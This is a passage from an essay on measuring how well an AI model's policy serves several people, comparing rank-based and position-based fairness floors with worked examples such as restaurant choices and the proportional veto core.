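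A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined someone with two buttons. One brings about the best possible world by that person's standards, and the other produces a taco. If the feasible set contains only the two buttons, pressing the taco button has a rank of 0. If it contains every conceivable arrangement of the world's atoms, nearly all of which would be lifeless, the world with the taco ranks close to 100%. The second figure is useless for judging the choice, because the person could never have brought about most of those arrangements.

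Harmful behaviour seems to belong in the comparison to the extent that there is a real chance of it. If we left out everything illegal or plainly harmful, an assistant would get no credit for not insulting callers. That is reasonable if assistants almost never insult callers, but if similar assistants sometimes do, Nadia would want to know that this one doesn't. Somebody therefore has to estimate the chance of harmful behaviour, which again requires choosing a reference distribution.

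### Rank as a minimum standard

A defender of rank can accept most of this and still use rank as a floor. Rank needs no unit, and a person can't gain influence by exaggerating how bad the worst outcome would be. A minimum rank could therefore protect each person from policies near the bottom of their own ordering, and another measure could be used to choose among the rest.

To find a policy in the proportional veto core, Alamdari and colleagues have each of n people in turn remove the remaining policies they like least, until each has removed slightly less than 1/n of the polytope's volume. The algorithm then picks the remaining policy whose positions in people's rankings have the highest total, as Alamdari and colleagues' method for quantile fairness does.

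This protection weakens as the problem gets larger. Some policy always gives everybody a rank of at least 1/e. In a polytope with ten dimensions, that rank guarantees a position of at least 4.5%, but in the warehouse problem it guarantees only 0.04%.

The size of the guaranteed rank also doesn't show how much people get. Suppose a hundred people each have a different favourite among a hundred restaurants. If the assistant orders from all of them equally often, its policy ranks at 63% for every person, but each person gets their favourite only one day in a hundred. With three people and three restaurants, the rank was lower, at 5/9, but each person got their favourite one day in three.

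A floor can also exclude a good result. In the example with assistants P and Q, requiring a rank of at least 50% for both people would rule out P, which gives Ben 95% of his best result, but allow Q, which gives Ana only 10% of hers.

We could instead set a floor on position, which doesn't require weighting the policies. With n people, the AI can always give everyone a position of at least 1/n by mixing their best policies in equal shares. For two people, that guarantees each of them a result at least halfway from their worst to their best. For the hundred people with different favourites, it guarantees only 1%, but this is accurate, because each of them gets the lunch they want 1% of the time.
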